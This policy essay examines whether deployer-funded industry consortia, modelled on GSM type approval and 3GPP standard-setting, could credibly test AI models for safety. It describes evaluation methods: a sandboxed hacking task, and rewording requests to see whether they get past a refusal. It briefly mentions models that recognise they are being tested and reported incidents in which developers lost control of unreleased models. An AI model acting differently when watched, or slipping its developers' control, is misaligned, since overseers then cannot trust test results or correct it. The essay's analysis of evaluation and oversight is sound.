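# Can telecom-style industry consortia produce credible AI safety evaluation?

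## The proposal, and who tests AI models now

An industry consortium is a permanent group of companies that sets shared rules and pays for shared work. Mobile telephony has relied on such groups since the 1980s. Mobile network operators helped write the technical standards that phones had to meet, and later helped certify phones against them. Manufacturers of phones and network equipment also took part, but they needed the operators as customers.

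The AI industry has a similar split between builders and buyers. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build models, and deployers such as banks, hospitals and phone operators use them in their own products or work. Developers mostly test their own models for safety, sometimes with outside help, and deployers mostly rely on what developers publish when deciding what to buy, although a few deployer-run testing schemes already exist.

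Under a telecom-style scheme, deployers would form and jointly fund a consortium to test models. Committees of members would agree on the tests a model must pass, the consortium would pay laboratories to run them, and members would buy only models that had passed. A single hospital cannot afford a team of specialists in model testing, and no large developer is likely to give one hospital the access it would need. A few hundred banks, hospitals and operators with a common budget and purchasing rule might have more success.

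The proposal is attractive largely because the developer does not pay the tester and no legislature has to pass a law. A bank that must answer to its customers for a chatbot's bad advice also has its own reasons to want an honest test. But a group of buyers may see no business case for testing for harm to outsiders, which is the kind of harm that worries many people most. If a model helps a stranger make a pathogen, for example, the people who fall ill are neither the model's buyer nor its seller.

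### What a phone goes through

Telecom has settled terms for this kind of work. A handset built for GSM, the digital mobile standard that spread from Europe in the 1990s, is enough to explain them.

A *specification* is a written statement of what a product must do. For an ordinary handheld phone in the 900 megahertz band, the GSM specification sets the maximum transmitting power at 2 watts, with a tolerance of 2 decibels either way in normal conditions, which allows about 1.3 to 3.2 watts. A *conformance test* checks whether the phone meets the specification. A technician connects the phone to an instrument that simulates a network, sets it to transmit at full power and measures the output. A phone that transmits at 2.1 watts passes and one that transmits at 4 watts fails, and a second laboratory should get the same result.

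*Type approval* is official permission to sell every phone of a given design after a few samples have passed a set of such tests. *Certification* is a statement by a recognised body that a product has met its requirements. The body need not be part of the state. The Global Certification Forum, which has certified phones since 1999, belongs to the industry. *Accreditation* applies to the test laboratory rather than the phone. An accreditor checks that the laboratory's instruments are calibrated and that its staff know how to use them.

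No one in this chain reconsiders whether 2 watts was the right limit. The people who wrote the specification decided that earlier. A phone can also pass every test and still have a fault that no test covers.

### What testers do with a model

A safety evaluation tests a model, or a system built on it, for dangerous abilities, harmful behaviour or weak safeguards. For example, to test whether a model could break into a company's computers, a tester sets up a small network, leaves a flaw in one machine, and hides a short string of characters on another machine that an intruder can reach only by exploiting the flaw. The model gets a command line, an instruction to find the string and a time limit. It succeeds if it returns the right string. The tester repeats this many times on many such networks and reports the share of attempts that succeed.

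That test measures an ability. To test a safeguard, the tester might make the same request through the commercial product and check whether the system refuses, and whether rewording the request gets past the refusal.

The scoring here is about as objective as a power meter reading, but the results are harder to interpret. A model that never finds the string may lack the ability, or the tester may have given it poor tools or too little time. Unlike phones, models also sometimes recognise that they are probably being tested. And there is no agreed success rate, equivalent to the 2-watt limit, above which a model is too dangerous to sell. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), a survey by a US digital-rights group, describes evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want as "notoriously difficult" to construct, and finds little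 agreement about which risks are the key ones. It adds that people find it hard to foresee how others will use or misuse a system in different settings. Deployers ought to be better at this for their own settings, since a hospital, for example, knows far better than the developer what its staff will ask of a model.

### Four conditions of credibility

Whoever runs the tests, an outsider has reason to believe the result only if the tester is independent of the company under test, can see enough, measures the risk that matters, and reports to someone who will act on a failure. These four conditions are called independence, access, validity and consequence.

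Independence depends on who pays and who votes on the rules, and at present it is weak even among outside testers. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* points out that many assessor organisations are small, and so vulnerable to direct financial dependence on the companies whose products they evaluate. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, reviewed the independence rules of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators, and found that their check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. The rules also let the evaluators' donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Whoever pays them, evaluators have a motive to be agreeable when a company controls access, because an unwelcome report might mean they aren't invited to the next evaluation. This motive is harder to write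 rules against.

Under a deployers' consortium, the developer would no longer pay the testers. Other threats to their independence could remain, because the testers would still need the developer to give them access to its models, and some large deployers also invest in developers.

Access covers what testers may see: only the public product, or also the model with its safeguards switched off, the records of its training and the developer's own test results. More access makes more kinds of test possible, but it does not make the tests good. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) starts from the fact that key developers have now committed to let outside evaluators in. That leaves open how to make the results useful, which is a question of validity, or whether the test measures the risk. In the hacking example, a tester with complete access and a badly designed network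 would still learn very little.

Consequence means what happens when a product fails the test. A phone without type approval was shut out of the market, but when a model does badly in a voluntary evaluation, its developer decides what happens next. A rule among deployers against buying models that fail would change this. Deployers look strongest on this condition, provided that enough of them keep to the rule when a failing model is the cheapest or the most capable.

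The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) makes a finer division than these four, listing eight factors that outside assessment needs to be effective. It also describes how a badly built system fails. Assessors may overlook the most consequential mechanisms of risk or neglect the harms that most affect people. Both are failures of validity that are easy to miss, because each test may be sound while the set of tests leaves out what matters. The system may also protect AI companies more than people, which is roughly what happens when it issues certificates without independence or consequence. The group's cautionary case is a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools. Its scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much. The warning applies with some force to a deployers' consortium, because it would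 choose its own scope, and banks would write tests for what harms banks.

### The developers' side

The main argument for leaving tests with developers is that they know their own models. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body founded by large developers, argues that internal teams have deep knowledge of their systems and development processes, and that outside assessment can complement internal safety work but not replace it. Outsiders bring independent methods, special expertise and a fresh perspective. The Forum considers them most valuable when a model is near or has reached a threshold of dangerous ability, and in highly specialised or classified fields where the developer may lack the data. The argument has considerable merit, because people who trained a model know where it behaved oddly, and a consortium's testers would start without that knowledge.

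Critics object that developers then decide what everyone else gets to know. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups wrote to the US Senate. The groups accused AI companies of not being fully transparent about incidents in which the companies lost control of unreleased models, and asked for mandatory, independent audits. They argued that voluntary commitments cover only what the companies allow.

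Developers have been moving towards outside testing. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported for NPR that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with third-party evaluators, amid doubts about both the science and the field's independence. At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX-owned xAI went further and signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with the White House. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes a four-point plan built on independent audits and internal controls. CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) also uses the phrase "morally binding", and describes the controls as voluntary.

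Dates followed in December. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company has agreed that by 31 December 2026 it will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to aim for an independent board committee to meet and review compliance. The companies have set no date for the auditors to finish, and the list of deadlines includes no penalty for missing one. A company can also meet every deadline and still hire its auditor a month before it has any standards for the auditor to check.

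Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, nonetheless calls the accord in many ways a positive step, because it charts a path towards a standard for self-regulation without waiting for a statute. It also commits rival companies to the same short list at the same time, which is more than each had promised alone. The sharpest complaint comes from Desai (2026), who in *Schellman CEO* sees a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who audits the auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI audits and would gain from a stricter rule, but the objection holds regardless. In telecom terms, the accord has something like certification but no equivalent of accreditation, and each company picks its own auditor.

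A planned industry body might fill that gap. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to set up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, as The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September. They modelled it on FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. According to a summary of the reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), the body would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Nobody has yet set out what it could do to a member that broke the rules. The companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and as of early December it does not appear to have launched.

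The comparison with FINRA makes the plan look somewhat stronger than it is. FINRA can fine brokers and expel them from the business, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises it. According to Stan, the three developers also wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, so they went ahead with a self-regulator that no federal agency would supervise.

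Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, first proposed the idea in July. He argued for industry funding because a body that tests the most powerful systems needs world-class staff and a great deal of computing power. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) also reports the response of Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller Canadian developer Cohere. Gomez accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, and said the dispute was about who writes the rules and whose interests they protect. Hassabis is probably right about the cost, and a deployers' consortium would have the same expenses. Gomez's complaint applies less directly to deployers because they have no rival model to keep out of the market, though the large ones could still write rules that suit the suppliers they already use.

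### The state's side

Unlike an industry consortium, a government can compel a developer to give evaluators access, and it can ban sales to all buyers, not just to the consortium's members. As of December 2026, neither the American nor the British testing body has such powers.

The American body is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a division of the Commerce Department that was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Developers share details with it voluntarily. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a November Associated Press report carried by ABC News, says the center has $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. Its director was gone within days of starting in April, the next one resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute is now also acting director.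 The center has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

Two anonymous former officials told the Associated Press that the White House connection was new, and that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report in The Information of a plan to move three senior CAISI officials there. Critics fear that political staff could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the center prominence and perhaps money. Both could happen. None of this shows that anyone has changed a finding, but now that publication has stopped, outsiders would struggle to tell if someone had.

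Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 created a classified assessment of models' hacking abilities. The government asks developers to hand over models above a classified threshold for up to 30 days before the first trusted partners receive them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert in a position to catch an error. Its author, Mingyan Liu, would give the assessment to federally funded research centres, which take no money from developers, and leave the final decision with the agencies. Telecom separates specification, testing and approval for much the same reason, and Liu's objection would also apply to a deployers' consortium that wrote the tests, ran them and issued the certificates.

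Britain's AI Security Institute has the larger budget and three years of experience in testing advanced models. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the Institute says it does not want to mandate requirements and offers its expertise to an industry-wide effort that might later produce formal technical standards. The argument for this approach is that developers cooperate more readily with a partner than with a regulator, but the approach also means that a bad test result does not oblige anyone to act. The Institute also observes that risks now emerge earlier, during development. This is a problem for any scheme that relies on purchasing, because buyers can test a model only once it is for sale. They cannot test one that the developer is still training or keeps for its own use.

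Three bills before the US Congress would supply the missing powers. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the newsletter *Transformer*. Each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to run evaluations of advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. The bills differ on who would do the testing.

| Bill | Main sponsors | Who would test | Rule for release |
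|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Lori Trahan | Independent verification organisations | Government may block dangerous models; no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff | Independent verification organisations | Developer needs a licence before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside the developers | Model must meet government standards; Commerce Secretary may block release |

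Independent verification organisations are outside assessors that certify models against set requirements, so the FRONTIER and MONITOR bills would put state power behind private testers. If developers choose and pay those testers, the law would preserve the financial dependence that weakens outside assessment today. The SAFE AI Act avoids this by using public employees, who would test models before release and also before internal use, a stage that no purchasing rule can cover. But it would tie the results more closely to whoever runs the Commerce Department, and CAISI's year is not an encouraging precedent.

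Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, but see delay as its biggest problem. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most of the act's measures would take effect after 18 months. If Congress had passed it in December 2026, those measures would have begun in mid-2028. Deployers can refuse to buy a model without an act of Congress, and could begin as soon as they agreed on what a model must pass.

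## How GSM phones were specified and approved, 1982 to 1999

During the 1980s a mobile phone from one European country usually did not work in another. The Nordic countries shared one analogue system, Britain adapted an American one, and France, Germany and Italy built their own. Each market was small, so phones stayed expensive. In June 1982 the Netherlands warned that incompatible systems would soon fill a newly opened radio band, around 900 megahertz, too. It sent the warning to CEPT, through which Western Europe's postal and telecommunications administrations cooperated. CEPT set up a working group, the Groupe Spécial Mobile, which first met that December. The group's initials became the name of the system.

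Much of the history comes from people who took part. Several of them, including the group's first chairman and the head of its French delegation, gave talks at an anniversary meeting in Cyprus in March 2007. They know who met whom and what the quarrels were about, but they were describing a success twenty years later, and their recollections cannot show what would have happened without the steps they consider decisive. *Elaboration of NMT and GSM Standards* (Manninen, 2002) is based largely on the committee's own papers and remarks that people have mostly forgotten GSM's troubled beginnings.

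### The choice of a radio design

The buyers were the operators, which in 1982 were generally government-controlled national monopolies, according to Dupuis (2007) in *Operators' cooperation in early GSM standardisation*. They regulated the market as well as serving it, and they protected their national manufacturers. Haug, who chaired the working group for its first ten years, recalled in *The Road To GSM* (2007) that CEPT's members rarely reached unanimity, and that compliance with common standards was voluntary and often poor.

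The group spent two years agreeing on what the system should do. In late 1984, France and Germany gave up a planned analogue network and committed to the future standard. That decision led to radio experiments in several countries, as Hillebrand, Rosenbrock and Hauser (2013) recount in *The Creation of Standards for Global Mobile Communication*. French researchers compared the prototypes in field trials in Paris over the winter of 1986–87, and in February 1987 the group met in Madeira to choose.

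It agreed that the system would be digital and that phones would share a frequency, each sending short bursts in its own time slot. The delegations disagreed over how wide the shared radio channel should be. Thirteen wanted a narrow one, which in the final design carried eight calls. France and Germany wanted a wide one, which the French manufacturer Alcatel was promoting. Alcatel's technology was ready-made and worked well, but much of it was proprietary. According to Haug, the French and German engineers preferred the narrow channel but their superiors preferred the wide one, so the decision rested with politicians.

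The two state administrations spent March and April trying to join the majority. On 19 May 1987 the ministers of France, Germany, Italy and Britain signed what Dupuis calls a "peace treaty" in Bonn, which confirmed the narrow channel. (*All agreed*, a chapter of the Swedish manufacturer Ericsson's company history, reports that the ministers of 15 countries signed or sent representatives, but Dupuis and Manninen both report four.) A majority of buyers had compared the alternatives and turned down a large supplier's design, which is roughly what a deployers' consortium would hope to do. Although manufacturers had no vote in the group, settling the matter still took four governments.

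### A dated promise to buy

At Britain's request, the Bonn declaration also called for a memorandum of understanding among operators, which was signed in Copenhagen on 7 September 1987. Hillebrand (2007), in *Milestones of the GSM/UMTS Development*, counts 15 operators from 13 countries as signatories. Manninen counts 14 operators and the British Department of Trade and Industry, so Hillebrand probably counted the department as an operator. The department had a substantial role in the memorandum, as one of its officials, Stephen Temple, had led the drafting.

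Temple told Ericsson's historians that the operators promised to build their next networks to the common standard and open them in 1991. Manninen also lists promises to let customers use their phones on one another's networks (roaming), build to the agreed interfaces, support the work on the standard, and set up an organisation for all this. The coverage targets were very broad and the text had no legal sanctions, and Manninen concludes that signing "did not require much".

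It nonetheless changed manufacturers' position. A manufacturer had to design chips and switching equipment years before anyone could use them, and no operator could open a network until that equipment existed. Given CEPT's record, a manufacturer that started early ran the risk that operators would extend their analogue networks instead. With the undertaking on the standard and the date, manufacturers knew which design would have a market and when they had to be ready to avoid losing the first orders to a rival. They had under three years. Manninen cites an estimate that at least ten manufacturers put in 300 million ecus (the currency unit that preceded the euro) and 5,000 man-years to compete for business worth about a billion ecus a year.

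After making the promise, the operators picked out the roughly 3,000 pages of specifications that a supplier would need, ran a coordinated tender in 1988 and signed ten contracts that autumn. Hillebrand and colleagues call this the point of no return.

Many signatories missed the common target date of 1 July 1991, and no country had a real commercial service before mid-1992. Manninen's tables put the first openings in four of the 13 signatory countries much later, in 1994 for Belgium and the Netherlands and 1995 for Italy and Spain. GSM survived the delays because manufacturers needed only enough early customers, and Germany supplied them. Germany had about 90% of all GSM subscribers in 1992, partly because its analogue network was short of capacity and partly because Mannesmann, a private newcomer, had no older network to fall back on.

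The GSM operators promised to buy, whereas deployers under the AI proposal would promise not to buy a model that fails evaluation. A GSM operator that was late mostly hurt itself, but a deployer that broke its promise would get a model that its competitors had refused. A promise not to buy therefore probably needs firmer enforcement than the memorandum had.

The operators' power over suppliers also had limits, as they found with patents. While companies were competing to have their speech-coding technology chosen, the committee would consider only those that agreed to license essential patents free of charge within the CEPT countries. Nearly all agreed. The operators later went further and tried to set up a "patent club" that manufacturers would have to join before they could supply equipment. Manninen thinks this plan failed probably because the American manufacturer Motorola resisted it.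 The manufacturers settled patents among themselves instead. Even national monopolies buying together could not dictate terms to a supplier that held something they needed. Deployers who ask a developer for deep access to its model would be in a similar position, and would do best to ask before they commit to buying.

### Manufacturers join the work

Until 1987 only the administrations took part in writing the standard. As the work turned to detailed specifications, they brought manufacturers' engineers into their delegations, because the committee needed people who knew how to build the equipment. In 1989 the whole group moved to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), founded the year before, where manufacturers could be members in their own right. Hillebrand and colleagues report that the group's working methods hardly changed but more people came and contributed.

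From then on, the companies whose phones would be tested helped write the tests. This made the process less independent, though it is hard to see how else the committee could have finished. In January 1990 it froze the first phase of the standard, some 5,000 pages, after which it would only correct errors and fill gaps. To get that far, it had postponed many planned services and kept little beyond telephony, roaming, call forwarding and call barring.

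### From a requirement to an approved phone

GSM phones take turns transmitting on a frequency, so each one has to transmit at the right power and stop when its time slot ends to avoid interfering with the others. GSM 05.05, a core specification covering radio transmission and reception, sets these requirements. A separate document, GSM 11.10, describes how to test them. By the second phase of the standard, GSM 11.10 contained more than 600 test cases in English prose, according to *Development of an ETSI Standard for Phase-2 GSM/DCS Mobile Terminal Conformance Testing* (Hu, Wattelet and Wang, 1997).

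Only some of those tests were compulsory. ETSI's *Digital cellular telecommunications system (Phase 2)* (1997), also called TBR 31 (for "technical basis for regulation"), listed the compulsory tests for phones in the newer 1800 megahertz band. For each test, it gave the item number in GSM 11.10, a reason for making the test compulsory, and the clause of a 1991 European directive on telecom equipment that justified it. Four of its entries show the range.

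| Item in GSM 11.10 | What the phone must do | Reason for making it compulsory | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.3-1 | Transmit at the right power and the right moment | A fault could spoil the call or interfere with other users of the spectrum | Laboratory test |
| 12.1.1 | Emit no stray signals during a call | A fault could interfere with other users of the spectrum | Laboratory test |
| 14.2.1 | Receive weak signals well enough | A fault could degrade speech or drop the call | Laboratory test |
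| 11.7 | Protect its serial number from unauthorised changes | Security mechanisms that rely on the number would fail | Special arrangement, such as a manufacturer's declaration |

The stray-signal test guards against harm to outsiders, and the directive gave regulators a reason to insist on it whether or not an operator saw a business case. The serial number is a security matter, and for that requirement a statement from the manufacturer could replace a measurement. This may have been unavoidable, because a laboratory can measure power in an afternoon, but to show that nobody can alter a serial number it would have to anticipate every method of tampering. The list left the safety of the phone's user to other directives.

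To run the power test, a laboratory needed a *system simulator*, an instrument that simulates a network. It could also test how a phone handles a call. itecspec's *26.9 Structured procedures*, a copy of a later version of the test specification, gives an example. The simulator presents a single cell with standard settings, and the phone starts idle and registered. At the end of the call, the simulator sends two closing messages, and the phone must then drop its signalling link.

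A national approval authority then decided on the application. If it approved the phone, the manufacturer gained the right to mark it with the words "CEPT GSM" and its serial number, whose first six digits identified the approved design. Other countries were supposed to accept the phone without testing it again. CEPT's *Type Approval Procedures and Free Circulation for GSM Mobile Stations* (1993) recommended that CEPT members recognise one another's approvals, ask for no individual licence, and let approved phones circulate freely. The European directive was to turn that recommendation into law within the Community.

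Approval was hard to get. In Cambridge Wireless' *The start of Cellular*, an engineer at TTPCom, a British firm that designed phone technology for other companies in the mid-1990s, recalls that the firm found it harder than expected to finish its design and pass the tests. As a result, about a dozen customers got their phones to market late.

### The phone shortage of 1991 and 1992

The approval system was not ready by the launch date. By 1991 engineers had made calls over the new networks, but no authority had approved a phone, as Sinclair (2007) recounts in *GSM Goes to Market*, a talk for the operators' association that grew out of the memorandum. George Schmitt, the head of Mannesmann's mobile business, took to saying that GSM stood for "God Send Mobiles". The approval requirements were complex, and laboratories had no simulator for testing phones against them.

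Manninen gives two causes. Manufacturers did not want to produce phones in volume while approval in one country did not guarantee approval in the next. And only one company, Rohde & Schwarz of Germany, was accredited as a European supplier of the test equipment. It fell behind schedule because ETSI did not approve the standard until May 1991, two months before the planned launch. The test specification also kept changing, with eight new versions in 1991 and 1992 according to the version history in 3GPP's *Specification #: 11.10*.

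The remedy was a simpler procedure called interim type approval, which CEPT recommended in 1991 and revised in 1992. It tested only speech, even if the phone had other functions. It required no trial on a live network, and the tests could use an interim simulator. In place of the missing tests, the manufacturer declared that its design met the full specification. CEPT's text describes the kinds of testing that were cut but gives no number of tests.

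The interim approval procedure had strong safeguards. A manufacturer had to apply for full approval at the same time and promise in writing to refit or replace every phone if the design later failed the full tests. Authorities could withdraw an interim approval immediately if a phone showed significant errors, and no interim approval could last beyond 1 January 1994.

Even this was too slow, so in May 1992 the operators' memorandum group decided to let manufacturers certify their own phones on some of the interim tests and kept independent testing for the rest. Manninen reports that the aim was to get round the lack of test equipment. An authority granted the first interim approval on 26 May. Phones with interim approval reached the market in June, about six months after Radiolinja in Finland and Vodafone in Britain had opened networks that almost nobody could use. Motorola's 3200, the first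 hand-held GSM phone, received approval on 3 September, according to Mobile Phone Museum's *Motorola International 3200*. One of Ericsson's phones followed in November.

Phones remained scarce all year. In Ericsson's *God send mobiles*, Mats Köhlmark recalls that only two models worked in Germany at the launch, and that their speech coders failed after a minute or so. Schmitt ordered 30,000 phones from Ericsson for delivery by the end of 1992. The first hand-held phones arrived three weeks late, but Schmitt did not invoke the penalty clause.

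The network operators had paid for networks that were earning nothing and had announced a launch date, so they wanted phones quickly. They took some of the tests away from independent testers. Deployers that have built a service around a model and are waiting for its next version would feel the same pressure. This pressure weakens the usual argument for putting buyers in charge of testing, which is that they want to know the truth about a product.

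The decision was still defensible, because most of the faults at stake would have annoyed callers, the manufacturer was liable for repairs, and full testing was to follow. A scheme for AI models could copy those terms where the likely harm is a wrong answer or a broken service. They are poorly suited to cases where a single misuse could do great damage, because fixing the model later would not undo the damage.

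### Whose mistake was it?

In the early 1990s, the British operators Cellnet and Vodafone worked with test laboratories and equipment makers on a simulator for the first GSM phones. Colin Hamling, who was then at Cellnet, recalls the work in *A Foundation for the Future*, an anniversary booklet from the Global Certification Forum (GCF). Whenever a phone and the simulator disagreed, the engineers had to ask which of the two was based on a misreading of the core specification. They had no phone or simulator that everybody accepted as correct to check against.

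Figures from the time support this account, though it is one man's memory, shared as part of an organisation's celebration of itself. In September 1994 ETSI began to turn the prose descriptions of the signalling tests into computer code, in part because prose could be ambiguous. Hu and colleagues, who worked on the conversion, report that the result had 324 test cases. Engineers ran them for more than a year against ten reference phones from four sources, and a third party audited the results. This led to more than 250 requests for changes. Of these, 63% fixed bugs in the tests, or about one fix for every two test cases, even though GSM had been on the market for years. Another 22% clarified a loosely specified interface to the tester, and only 15% followed changes in the GSM standard.

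So an early failure might not be the phone's fault, and an early pass could mean that the phone and the simulator shared the same misreading. The engineers could resolve such disputes because both sides accepted the core specification as the authority, even where its wording was unclear. They could decide what the text meant and correct whichever device was wrong. Evaluators of AI models have no equivalent text for most of the behaviour that worries people. If a developer and a tester disagreed about whether the test or the model was at fault, a consortium would first have to write down what counts as correct behaviour.

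### What the operators did and what the state did

The operators did much of the practical work. They set the requirements, ran the tender, and paid for a shared simulator when no one else would, later through a joint company, GSM Facilities Ltd. Their memorandum group also wrote a test specification that governments then took over. In June 1992 the European Community notified its trading partners that it would base a draft regulation for GSM phones on this 166-page document. The notice was circulated under GATT, the treaty system that then governed world trade (GATT 1992). Anyone who wanted a copy of the specification had to write to the operators' secretariat in Dublin.

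But governments were involved at nearly every step. A June 1987 directive required European Community members to reserve part of the 900 megahertz band exclusively for GSM by January 1991. Manufacturers therefore could not sell rival systems for use in that part of the band, and an operator that regretted its promise could not use those frequencies for anything else. Temple (2007), in *GSM MOU*, credits regulators with providing the spectrum and with a policy of licensing two competing GSM operators per country, and the memorandum with the commitment to buy. The European Commission helped pay for the coded tests. Connecting an unapproved phone was illegal, so the operators did not have to police one another's purchases.

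Not all participants give governments this much credit. Dupuis advises others not to expect too much from politicians, and recalls that the Commission's experts doubted that the group would ever agree. Yet Dupuis represented the French state administration, and in the same talk describes the ministers' treaty that ended the quarrel over the radio design. Because the operator, the regulator and the owner were often branches of one government, the same decision can be correctly credited to both the operators and the state.

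GSM is therefore good evidence that organised buyers can specify a product, pay for test equipment and draw manufacturers into a new market, but weak evidence that they can enforce testing without a legal requirement. They had to try to do so at the end of the 1990s, when a new European directive ended compulsory testing of whether phones worked properly with networks.

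## How 3GPP writes standards, and studies of who prevails there

Even a voluntary testing scheme needs a written standard to test against. The Third Generation Partnership Project (3GPP) has written mobile standards since 1998, including the specifications for 3G, 4G and 5G. It grew out of the ETSI group responsible for GSM. Operators, manufacturers and chip makers vote on the same terms in 3GPP, whereas only the buyers had a vote in GSM's early years. Most of 3GPP's meeting records are public, so researchers can count who attends, who proposes text and whose text the others accept.

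### Members, groups and votes

3GPP is a joint project of seven regional standards organisations, two from Japan and one each from Europe, the United States, China, India and South Korea, and has no legal personality of its own. A company joins one of these organisations and then registers with 3GPP, promising to contribute to the work and to use the results as far as feasible. Working groups do most of the drafting. They report to a few larger specification groups, such as the one for radio access networks (RAN), and a coordination group above those adopts new work and hears appeals. 3GPP publishes specifications that manufacturers can build to in numbered sets called releases. Release 8, for example, introduced 4G.

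In its current working procedures, 3GPP (2026) asks every group to seek consensus, which it defines as general agreement with no sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. If consensus fails, the chair can call a vote, and a proposal passes with 71% of the votes cast, not counting abstentions. When two designs compete, the chair chooses which one goes to the vote first, so a design that most members merely find acceptable can win before the other is voted on.

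If a small minority keeps objecting, the chair declares a "working agreement" and work continues on the majority's plan. Any member can challenge the agreement up to seven days before the meeting set for a possible vote. If fewer than 71% support the agreement in that vote, the group must reverse every change based on it.

Votes belong to member organisations, and one company may own several of them. *Unpacking 3GPP standards* (Baron, Gupta and Roberts, 2015) reports that Vodafone's Spanish and Irish companies, among others, were listed as members alongside their parent. In February 2024, 3GPP limited each corporate group to 16 votes in a ballot, with no more than eight through any one regional partner. This limit is fairly loose, since four corporate groups using all their votes could together block a proposal if members cast 200 votes, when 59 against are enough.

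A year later 3GPP added rules on who leads the working groups, each of which has a chair and up to two vice-chairs. Unless nobody else stands, companies based in the same partner's region may hold no more than two of the three posts, and a region that has held two for four years may then hold only one. These rules balance regions and corporate groups but don't reserve votes or posts for operators, so manufacturers could fill every post in a working group without breaking the rules.

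### From proposal to frozen text

One feature that went through this system is 1024QAM, which packs ten bits of data into each radio symbol. RCR Wireless News' *R&D to patents* lists it among the topics of RAN1, the working group for the basic design of the radio signal. Such a feature usually starts as a study item. Companies submit papers on it, and the group sets out the options in a technical report. For the feature to go further, at least four members must support a work item by name, and 3GPP expects them to help draft the text.

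Before each meeting, engineers submit documents called contributions, many of which propose solutions or wording. The author presents the contribution, and any delegate can object. The author must then work with the objector and bring back a revised version, sometimes several times. If they still disagree, the chair can call a vote. Once a specification is about 80% complete, the parent group can approve it. After that, any change requires a change request with the exact new wording. When the specification is about 99% complete, the parent group freezes the text, and the regional partners publish it as their own standard.

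Specifications still change after 3GPP freezes them. Of the 152,854 change requests that Baron and colleagues collected for 1994 to 2012, 58% were essential corrections, which mostly fix errors or ambiguities. New features are normally not allowed after the freeze, although a specification group can agree to an exception, according to What the Spec's *The IETF, and reading the record*, part of an unofficial guide to 3GPP.

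Two more working groups turn the feature into something a laboratory can test. RAN4 sets the minimum radio performance, and RAN5 writes the conformance tests for phones. What the Spec's *How the work gets done* explains that they produce separate documents because, in a single document, every clarification of a test would also change the requirement. According to 3GPP's *General Considerations*, RAN5 generally writes one test for each clause of RAN4's requirements for 4G phones. That makes it hard to drop an awkward requirement at the testing stage without anyone noticing.

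A task force of 20 experts writes the programs for the tests that run as computer code. According to ETSI's *3GPP Testing*, only this code is valid for certification by bodies such as the Global Certification Forum. The tests also need a lot of correction. In Baron and colleagues' data, two of the ten specifications with the most change requests were conformance specifications for phones, with more than 2,000 requests each.

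Under this arrangement, different groups write the requirement and the test, but a manufacturer can send engineers to both, to argue about a limit in RAN4 and about how to measure it in RAN5.

### Who does the drafting

Baron and colleagues gathered 301,316 contributions to 3GPP's working groups from 2005 to 2013, leaving out the GSM radio group because its records were unavailable. Of the 492 companies that attended meetings, nine (about 2%) submitted 60% of the contributions, though the concentration varied by subject. A third of the companies submitted nothing.

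| Working group | What it writes | Companies attending | Companies contributing | Share of contributions from its ten most active companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA1 | Services the system should offer | 185 | 132 | 47% |
| SA3 | Security | 123 | 83 | 71% |
| RAN1 | Basic design of the radio signal | 205 | 105 | 64% |
| RAN4 | Radio performance limits | 211 | 125 | 72% |
| RAN5 | Conformance tests for phones | 157 | 74 | 73% |

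Companies took part most widely in deciding what the system should offer. In RAN5, which writes the conformance tests for devices, fewer than half of the attendees proposed anything. A deployers' consortium might well divide in the same way, with many banks and hospitals ready to list their concerns but few able to write tests for them.

These counts measure effort better than influence. RCR Wireless News' *Linking 3GPP activities to influence and patents* points out that a change request can be anything from a critical input to a spelling correction. The working groups approved 27% of contributions, so Baron and colleagues conclude that less than a third of proposals reach the standard. That probably understates the success rate, because a revised proposal can count as a new document and many contributions were only discussion papers or letters between groups. While 7% of contributions were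 rejected or withdrawn, another 15% were never discussed, usually for lack of time. The chair decides what the meeting will discuss, so control of the agenda may matter more than the voting threshold.

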